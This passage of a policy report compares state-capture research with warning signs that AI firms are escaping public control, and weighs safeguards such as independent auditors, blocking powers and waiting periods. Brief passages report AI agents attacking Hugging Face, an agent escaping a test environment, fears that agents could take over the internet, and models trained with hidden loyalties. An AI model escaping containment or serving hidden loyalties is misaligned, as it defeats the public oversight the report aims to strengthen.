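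A rising score is not a reliable forecast either. In 61 countries the score changed by at least 10 points between the first period and the last, and some countries reversed direction, such as Armenia, where it rose sharply and then fell, and Serbia, where it fell and then rose. Kaufmann leaves open whether growing capture makes a democracy more likely to become an autocracy. Researchers can use the index to choose which countries to examine more closely, but it gives no warning about a particular firm.

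### Clusters of suspicious contracts in Hungary

Government contracts give more detailed and recent evidence. In *From corruption to state capture*, Fazekas and Tóth gave each of about 16,000 Hungarian contracts a risk score between 0 and 1, which rose with red flags such as a single bidder, an unpublished call for bids or unusually long conditions for bidders. They checked that these flags were associated with less competition. For example, when an agency gave firms five days or less to bid, including a weekend, the probability of a single bid was 21 percent higher than when it gave them more than 20 days.

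Fazekas and Tóth then looked at which agencies had awarded the risky contracts. Suppose 40 of a government's 100 contracts look suspicious. If they are spread evenly across its agencies, the government has a corruption problem. If all 40 come from four agencies that keep buying from the same few firms, those firms may control the agencies.

By this method, about 60 percent of the public bodies and suppliers in the Hungarian study were partly or fully captured, both before and after the change of government in 2010. The share stayed the same even though only about a quarter of the suppliers appear in both periods. Similarly, Russian regions kept giving out favours after the oligarchs lost theirs. The turnover in Hungary differs from a story Kaufmann retells about a palace chef, whose menus hardly changed from one president to the next because the dinner guests stayed the same.

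The 60 percent figure is probably too high. In the first period, the "partly captured" group had an average risk score of 0.30, barely above the "clean" group's 0.27, while the fully captured group averaged 0.55. The score is also a weak guide to political connections, since firms with them scored only 0.011 higher than firms without them. Fazekas and Tóth add that their method misses most of the more sophisticated corruption.

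Contract records can reveal a change sooner than a national index, but tenders take time, so the Hungarian study left out the first eight months after the election. The method works less well for AI firms, because it needs thousands of contracts and governments buy their most important AI systems through a few very large ones. Officials can still check whether each of those contracts had a single bidder or a rushed deadline.

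### Which institutions captors weaken first

Dávid-Barrett divides the targets of capture into three groups. Captors change the rules, for example by permitting anonymous campaign donations or blocking whistleblower protections. They control how officials apply the rules, through budgets, contracts and appointments. They also disable the bodies that could expose them, such as courts, auditors, the press and universities.

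Appointments are useful evidence because governments usually announce them. An appointee's later actions are harder to trace. Appointees who want to keep their jobs can guess what their patron wants, so there may be no order for an investigator to find. Some governments increase the pressure to please the patron by appointing officials only in an "acting" capacity.

Attacks on auditors and prosecutors may be an early sign of capture, but they don't always come first. Dávid-Barrett suggests that captors in a democracy may have to weaken such watchdogs before they can change the constitution. But Viktor Orbán's government won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010 and immediately used it to rewrite the constitution. A firm has no such majority, so it is more likely to start with the watchdogs.

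### Why capture leaves more traces in strong states

Ismail compares countries by how strong their institutions are and how democratic they are. Where institutions are strong, people trying to capture them have to change them formally, which leaves records. President Zuma's allies couldn't simply ignore South Africa's police and revenue service, so they disbanded an elite police unit, the Scorpions, and reorganized the revenue service with the help of a report by the consulting firm Bain. South Africa was also free enough for journalists to publish what they found.

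Malaysia had fairly strong institutions but less freedom. Its prime minister, Najib Razak, also made himself finance minister, and his circle exempted the state investment company 1MDB from money-laundering controls that applied to other state funds. An exemption for one company is a warning sign that outsiders could have noticed before leaked emails exposed the scandal in 2015. The government then made the auditor general's report on 1MDB an official secret, but it couldn't silence the foreign press.

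In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, institutions are so weak that politicians, soldiers and businesspeople can make deals without changing any rules. Outsiders often hear only rumours that they can't verify.

Ismail's comparison covers only a handful of countries, none of them a democracy with weak institutions. It also omits cases that nobody has exposed, so capture in strong states may be harder to see than the known cases suggest. Still, it gives good reason to watch appointments, reorganizations and legal amendments in the United States and Europe. Ismail also points out that captors in democracies tend to leave elections alone at first, so a fair election doesn't prove that regulators are safe from capture.

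Strong public institutions reveal much less about what happens inside a private company than inside a government. A government has to publish a new law, but an AI firm can start using a more capable model internally without telling anyone.

### Why most alarms would be false

Ordinary lobbying and capture can look alike. Dávid-Barrett considers lobbying useful when it tells legislators about effects they hadn't foreseen, and more suspicious when it relies on money instead of evidence or happens in private. But many legitimate meetings are private too. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, which paid kickbacks for overpriced state contracts, organized itself to match the government, so its chief executive dealt with the president and his subordinates dealt with officials at their own level. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for a normal government relations department.

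Other signs also have innocent explanations. Ismail's *Is state capture coming to the United States?*, written after the 2024 election, warned Americans about reorganizations that promise to save money, because the capture of South Africa's revenue service began with one. But some agencies are inefficient. Revolving-door hiring, in which people move between an agency and the industry it oversees, is too common in the United States to be much help in singling out one firm. Ang (2024) found more of it there than in China. An AI regulator also needs people who have built AI models, and most such people have worked for AI firms.

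When few firms are dangerous, even a fairly reliable warning sign can flag more harmless firms than dangerous ones. Suppose 5 firms in 100 are on their way to controlling their regulator, and a sign appears in 80 percent of those firms and 20 percent of the others. It will flag 4 dangerous firms and 19 harmless ones. If an investigator waits for two independent signs of this quality, about 7 firms will be flagged, of which about 3 will be dangerous. Waiting for three signs makes about three-quarters of the alarms real, but misses about half of the dangerous firms.

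This calculation assumes that the signs occur independently, but they often don't. One budget cut, for example, can reduce a regulator's staff and delay its investigations. Two signs from different parts of Dávid-Barrett's framework, such as a suspicious amendment and an attack on an auditor, are therefore stronger evidence than two signs from the same agency.

The table rates nine signs on the three questions. The ratings are judgements based on a few cases, because nobody has counted how often each sign gives a false alarm.

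| Sign | Does it come early? | Can outsiders measure it? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that name or fit one firm | Sometimes | Yes, once the text is public | Some; a rule may fit few firms for good reasons |
| Rules drafted by the regulated | Yes | Only if the drafts become public | Many; firms often supply drafts |
| Regulators stripped of staff or powers | Usually | Yes | Some; general budget cuts look the same |
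| Public functions with a single supplier | Yes | Partly; some contracts are secret | Many, especially with new technology |
| Revolving-door hiring | Yes | Partly | Very many |
| Retaliation against critics | Sometimes | Partly; lawsuits are public but threats are not | Some; critics can also be wrong |
| Weakened auditors and researchers | Often | Partly | Some |
| Delayed incident reports | Sometimes | Only after the incident becomes known | Some; the firm may not have known either |
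| A growing gap between internal and released models | Yes | Hardly at all | Many; firms normally test models before release |

### Signs to watch in AI firms

No researcher has validated any of these signs for AI firms. Validating them would require several cases in which a government lost control of an AI firm and several in which it kept control, and there are only a few leading firms to study. The readings in the next table are rough starting points. Each would justify an inquiry, but none would prove wrongdoing.

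| Sign | Equivalent for AI firms | Data source | Reading that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that name or fit one firm | An exemption or threshold that helps only one or two developers | Bills and amendments; firms' published revenue | A late amendment helps one or two firms and no legislator explains it publicly |
| Rules drafted by the regulated | A law or technical standard that copies a firm's text | Published or leaked drafts compared with the final text | The enforcement clauses match a firm's draft and no independent expert has assessed them |
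| Regulators stripped of staff or powers | A public testing institute loses engineers or access to models | Budgets, staff figures, laws and testing agreements | Technical staff fall by a fifth in a year, or the institute loses access to models before release |
| Public functions with a single supplier | An essential service that runs on one firm's model | Government contract records and agencies' lists of AI systems | No tested replacement could take over within three months |
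| Revolving-door hiring | Officials who test, regulate or buy models move to the firms that make them | Ethics disclosures, lobbying registers and online career profiles | An official handles a firm's case while seeking a job there, or a quarter of a team joins AI firms within a year |
| Retaliation against critics | Lawsuits, campaign spending or dismissals aimed at legislators, researchers or employees | Court records, campaign finance reports and whistleblower complaints | Officials drop or weaken a measure after a firm attacks one of its supporters |
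| Weakened auditors and researchers | A firm replaces its auditor or cuts off outside researchers | Audit reports and the researchers' own accounts | The change comes within a year of a critical finding |
| Delayed incident reports | A firm is slow to report dangerous behaviour by its models | Dates in incident reports; company logs, if officials can obtain them | The firm takes more than 72 hours, or outsiders discover over a quarter of its known serious incidents first |
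| A growing gap between internal and released models | A firm's own model pulls further ahead of anything the public can use | Firms' risk reports, government evaluators and employees | The firm uses a model for three months without outside tests, or the gap grows in two reports in a row |

Events in 2026 roughly show how these readings would work. OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach would have triggered the warning on incidents. The Defense Department needed more than seven months to replace Claude, which would have triggered the warning on suppliers. The dependence was real, but the department still dropped the firm, so the warning would not have meant that the department had lost control. The campaign against Alex Bores is harder to classify, because the governor had pressed for lower fines in New York's AI law well before the primary.

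Firms can also learn to avoid showing the warning signs. A company that knows officials are counting the former regulators it hires can employ them through a lobbying firm instead. Incident reports are especially easy to misread, because a firm that looks carefully for problems will report more of them than one that doesn't. The share of incidents that outsiders discover first is a better measure than the total, although it depends on how hard outsiders are searching.

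The gap between internal and released models is the most difficult sign to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether a firm is keeping a model private because it is dangerous, as a regulator would want, or because the firm gains an advantage from using it alone. To measure the gap, evaluators would have to give the internal model and the best released one the same tests, and repeat them often enough to see whether the difference was growing. Release dates alone would not be enough because, as Cotra argues, a steady lead in months can hide a growing lead in ability.

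## Which safeguards could keep AI firms under public control?

An official who notices one of these warning signs can do little about it without information, staff and legal powers. In late 2026 several leading AI firms were asking governments to take on such powers. Their support is a reason to judge each safeguard by how it works, since a firm may support a rule because it is weak or hurts a rival.

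### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

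1. Each leading firm gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
2. Firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. The law would cover only firms at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

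1. Firms assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed evaluators test models and can block both their release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the firms.
4. Firms wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Firms may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

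Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and firms to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they obey the law, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws.

Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. They also follow a period of rapid work. In early November,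 ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the firm was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must still limit how capable AI becomes relative to them. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a firm would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

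OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, but it doesn't directly show whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its users. To compare scores, firms would also need to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training.

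*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the memo a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the memo but perhaps not to OpenAI, which says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a test environment.

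### How outsiders could see what a firm is doing

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a statement Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators who work inside the firm can look for what it left out and check both the finished model and how the firm trains it.

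Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Their record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them. Embedded evaluators may also hesitate to criticize people they work with every day, or a firm that can withdraw their access. A law could reduce both dangers by having a public body choose the evaluators, move them between firms and receive their reports directly.

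Who chooses the auditor matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, had them paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck their work. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Under Illinois's AI law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Random assignment would be a simple improvement, although an AI safety assessment is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

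Incident reporting works best when people don't fear punishment for every report. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported promptly. An AI law could likewise punish a late report more heavily than the incident itself. This wouldn't reveal incidents the firm hasn't noticed.

Employees can reveal what a firm wants to hide. A leaked tape brought down Montesinos in Peru, and leaked emails helped bring down President Zuma in South Africa. But employees at AI firms may lose stock worth millions if they speak out, and they can't always tell what their employer will tolerate. Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote to its oversight bodies that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot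 make AI safe on its own*). They also denied leaking to the press. Their letter gives only their side, but staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

Whistleblower laws can let employees report abuses to a regulator in confidence and protect them from being fired for it. This protection loses its value if AI takes over the sensitive work, because there may be no employee left to notice an abuse.

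### Who should pay for the regulator and draft its rules?

A regulator that depends on Congress for its yearly funding can lose its staff after it annoys a powerful firm. The agency that supervises America's national banks instead charges them fees, and can pay its staff more than most of the civil service earns. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at its third-quarter rate, almost seven times what Congress gave the American AI institute in 2024. A public body could not match the AI firms' stock awards, but it could offer enough to attract engineers who care about the work.

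Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision, another American bank regulator, got more than a tenth of its income from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Some lenders could choose their regulator, so the office had reason to be lenient. Congress later abolished the office. An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the rate and firms could not choose their regulator.

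Limits on political spending reduce how much influence a firm can buy, but American law allows few of them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Congress could still require political groups to disclose their funders sooner. The 2026 midterms suggest that disclosure can make an unpopular industry's money less effective. Firms might respond by spending more on lobbying or research institutes, as Russian regions did when they replaced tax breaks with subsidies.

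Open drafting is a relatively inexpensive safeguard. A legislature can publish each draft of a law, name whoever proposed each clause and ask independent experts to assess how well each clause could be enforced. The EU did some of this in 2024 and 2025, when independent experts published several drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. There is little evidence that openness prevents regulatory capture, and large firms can submit far more comments than anyone else. But open drafting would at least let the public see when a legislator had copied a firm's text.

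### The power to block training or release

Poland's securities regulator was effective partly because firms couldn't sell shares to the public without its permission. American drug regulation shows why it matters what happens when a regulator doesn't act. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. At the time, a drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the regulator objected, so the official in charge, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more data to prevent approval. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so officials no longer had to find a new objection every two months.

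If an AI law lets a firm release its model unless officials object in time, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through. If the firm needs approval first, it has a strong reason to supply information quickly, but a slow regulator could delay useful models for months. A president could also withhold approval to punish a firm for its opinions. Clear criteria and a fast appeal would reduce that danger, provided the model stayed off the market during the appeal.

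Blocking training is harder than blocking a release, because training may begin without anyone outside the firm knowing. Blocking it therefore depends on evaluators embedded in the firm or on records from the companies that supply computing power.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is a more limited form of this power. He suggests 60 to 90 days, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The table shows how many generations of models a firm could develop in a year if it did no useful work on the next generation during the wait.

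| Time to develop one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 4.5 |

A 75-day wait would have a modest effect at first but would matter much more as research sped up. It would limit a firm to about five generations of models a year, whereas Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The real effect would be smaller, because a firm could keep working with its older models or divide one large improvement into many small ones, none of which counted as a much more capable model. No government has tried such a rule.

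### Is this regulatory capture?

Trump adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because, he says, "big labs can absorb" the fixed costs but the makers of small custom models can't. He also objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what developers use to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

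Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. If audits and evaluators cost every firm $20 million a year, a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 percent of it on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent. Rules that impose such costs would protect the leading firms from newcomers.

Thresholds largely answer this objection. Under the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, the startup would pay nothing, and a firm just above the line would pay 4 percent. Amodei's version would exempt anyone far from the frontier, and Congress could raise a computing threshold as leading models grew.

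But a revenue threshold would miss a firm that sold very little and kept a powerful model for its own use. A law could close this gap by also covering any firm that spent more than a set amount on computing power. This would cover some well-funded newcomers, so Sacks's objection would still apply to them.

Others reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a good reason for some basic rules on small models, but it conflicts with the promise to leave small developers alone, so the firms can't fully rely on both replies.

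Some critics share Sacks's distrust of the firms but want stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes rules that change commercial incentives but asks why the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise argues that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

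Narrower thresholds probably wouldn't satisfy Sacks. He thinks safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If Congress left safety to the developers, the largest ones would in effect write the rules. A better test for capture is whether the final law keeps competitors out for reasons that have little to do with safety. Congress may soon have to apply that test, because Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

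### May competing firms agree to slow down?

Any firm may legally slow down by itself. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI firms needed the government's permission to do so. But a firm that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, and even Anthropic's six-week delay could erase a large part of any lead it has.

An agreement among competitors might break antitrust law, which generally forbids them to limit what they sell. A worthy purpose may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition led to unsafe buildings.

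In his first essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers may struggle to win on public statements alone, because American courts usually protect companies that jointly ask for a law.

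Most of the antitrust experts questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group, but the experts' caution makes sense because firms allowed to agree on safety delays could also use their meetings to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, because the firms would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

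### How to depend less on one firm

A government can punish a supplier more easily if it has another one ready. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several providers, and the Defense Department showed that this can work when it replaced Claude. But agencies would have to test the replacement regularly to keep the option open. Rival models may also have the same faults because developers train them in similar ways.

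Having several suppliers also makes it harder for one firm to refuse an abusive order. Davidson and colleagues want AI firms to put rules against helping with a coup into their contracts with governments. But the Defense Department avoided Anthropic's restrictions by turning to firms with looser terms. These rules would therefore need to be the same for every supplier, which probably requires a law.

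Public computing capacity would let universities and regulators test models without asking a firm for access. The American government set a precedent in the 1930s when it built the Tennessee Valley Authority's power stations partly to show what electricity ought to cost. California's AI law includes plans for a public computing cluster. A public cluster is unlikely to match firms that spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would be more useful for checking their models than for competing with them.

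Governments could instead try to keep several firms evenly matched so that none could dominate. Cotra warns that this may worsen the race. A firm with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety tests and stay ahead, but a firm with a two-week lead would fall well behind. A compulsory wait would ease this conflict between limiting firms' power and leaving time for safety, because every firm would lose the same amount of time.

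Cotra proposes two other remedies. The first would require firms to sell outsiders any model they use internally. The leading firm could no longer keep a decisive advantage to itself, and governments could defend themselves with the same model. But the buyers might include criminals, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their strongest models are too dangerous to release. Anthropic's pause on releases protects the public from misuse but lets the gap between internal and released models grow. A safer version of the remedy would give access only to government evaluators and approved defenders, though the firm would remain far ahead of its competitors.

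Her second proposal would require firms to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Davidson and colleagues would have independent teams examine the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and would use security systems to restrict even senior executives. They also want a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

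Obeying the law is hard to define. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the law itself. No one yet has a reliable test for hidden loyalties in a highly capable model. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that a leader acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others are harder to remove if they work efficiently and their supporters have made a convincing case for them. They also think leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity, and that safeguards could keep such an opportunity from arising.

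### What Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can do

Both firms have bodies that are supposed to put their mission ahead of profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Those directors could replace the chief executive or stop a release. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026).

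The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but they would keep this vote even if they did. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to abandon a safety measure, but they also can't restrain the founders. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. On paper, this power is stronger than the trust's, because the committee doesn't have to replace anyone first.

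OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last without the support of staff and investors. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees can also use their power against management. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a more recent case, using internal messages.

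Neither body answers to voters, so the public can't remove members who make bad decisions. A trust or foundation may stop a reckless executive, but it can't make a rival firm follow the same rules. Amodei himself now says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

### Which safeguards should come first?

The table ranks the safeguards by strength of evidence, strongest first. The order is a judgement, since most of the evidence comes from other industries.

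| Safeguard | Evidence | How late can a government or firm adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors the firm doesn't choose | Good: the Gujarat experiment | Fairly late, but auditors need time to learn the work |
| Power to block a release | Moderate to good: Polish licences and American drug approval | Before the release of a dangerous model |
| Whistleblower protection | Moderate: leaks in Peru and South Africa | Late, while people still do the sensitive work |
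| Incident reporting | Moderate: aviation | Late, though it can't undo earlier incidents |
| Several suppliers | Moderate: the replacement of Claude | Before one firm moves far ahead |
| Independent funding and better pay | Mixed: bank regulators | Early, because hiring experts takes years |
| Embedded evaluators | Mixed: bank supervisors | Fairly late, if firms cooperate |
| Trusts and foundations | Weak: OpenAI's board in 2023 | Early, before investors and founders settle their rights |
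| Open drafting | Limited | Before the legislature votes |
| Limits on political spending | Limited | Early, because court rulings stand in the way |
| Public computing capacity | Limited | Early, because construction takes years |
| Waiting period before AI improves AI | None yet | Before AI does most AI research |
| Selling internal models to outsiders | None yet | Before the gap becomes large |
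| Training AI to obey the law | None yet | Before armies and police rely on it |

If a government waits for evidence before adopting the last three safeguards, they might be useless by the time it acts. It could test them on a small scale now, for example by having evaluators measure whether Anthropic's 14-day wait slows its research at all. Governments also have to start hiring early, because auditing, blocking a release and testing a replacement model all need experts whom most of them don't yet employ. Legislators can pass whistleblower protection and incident reporting laws quickly after a scandal, when they are most willing to act, but governments can't train evaluators that quickly.
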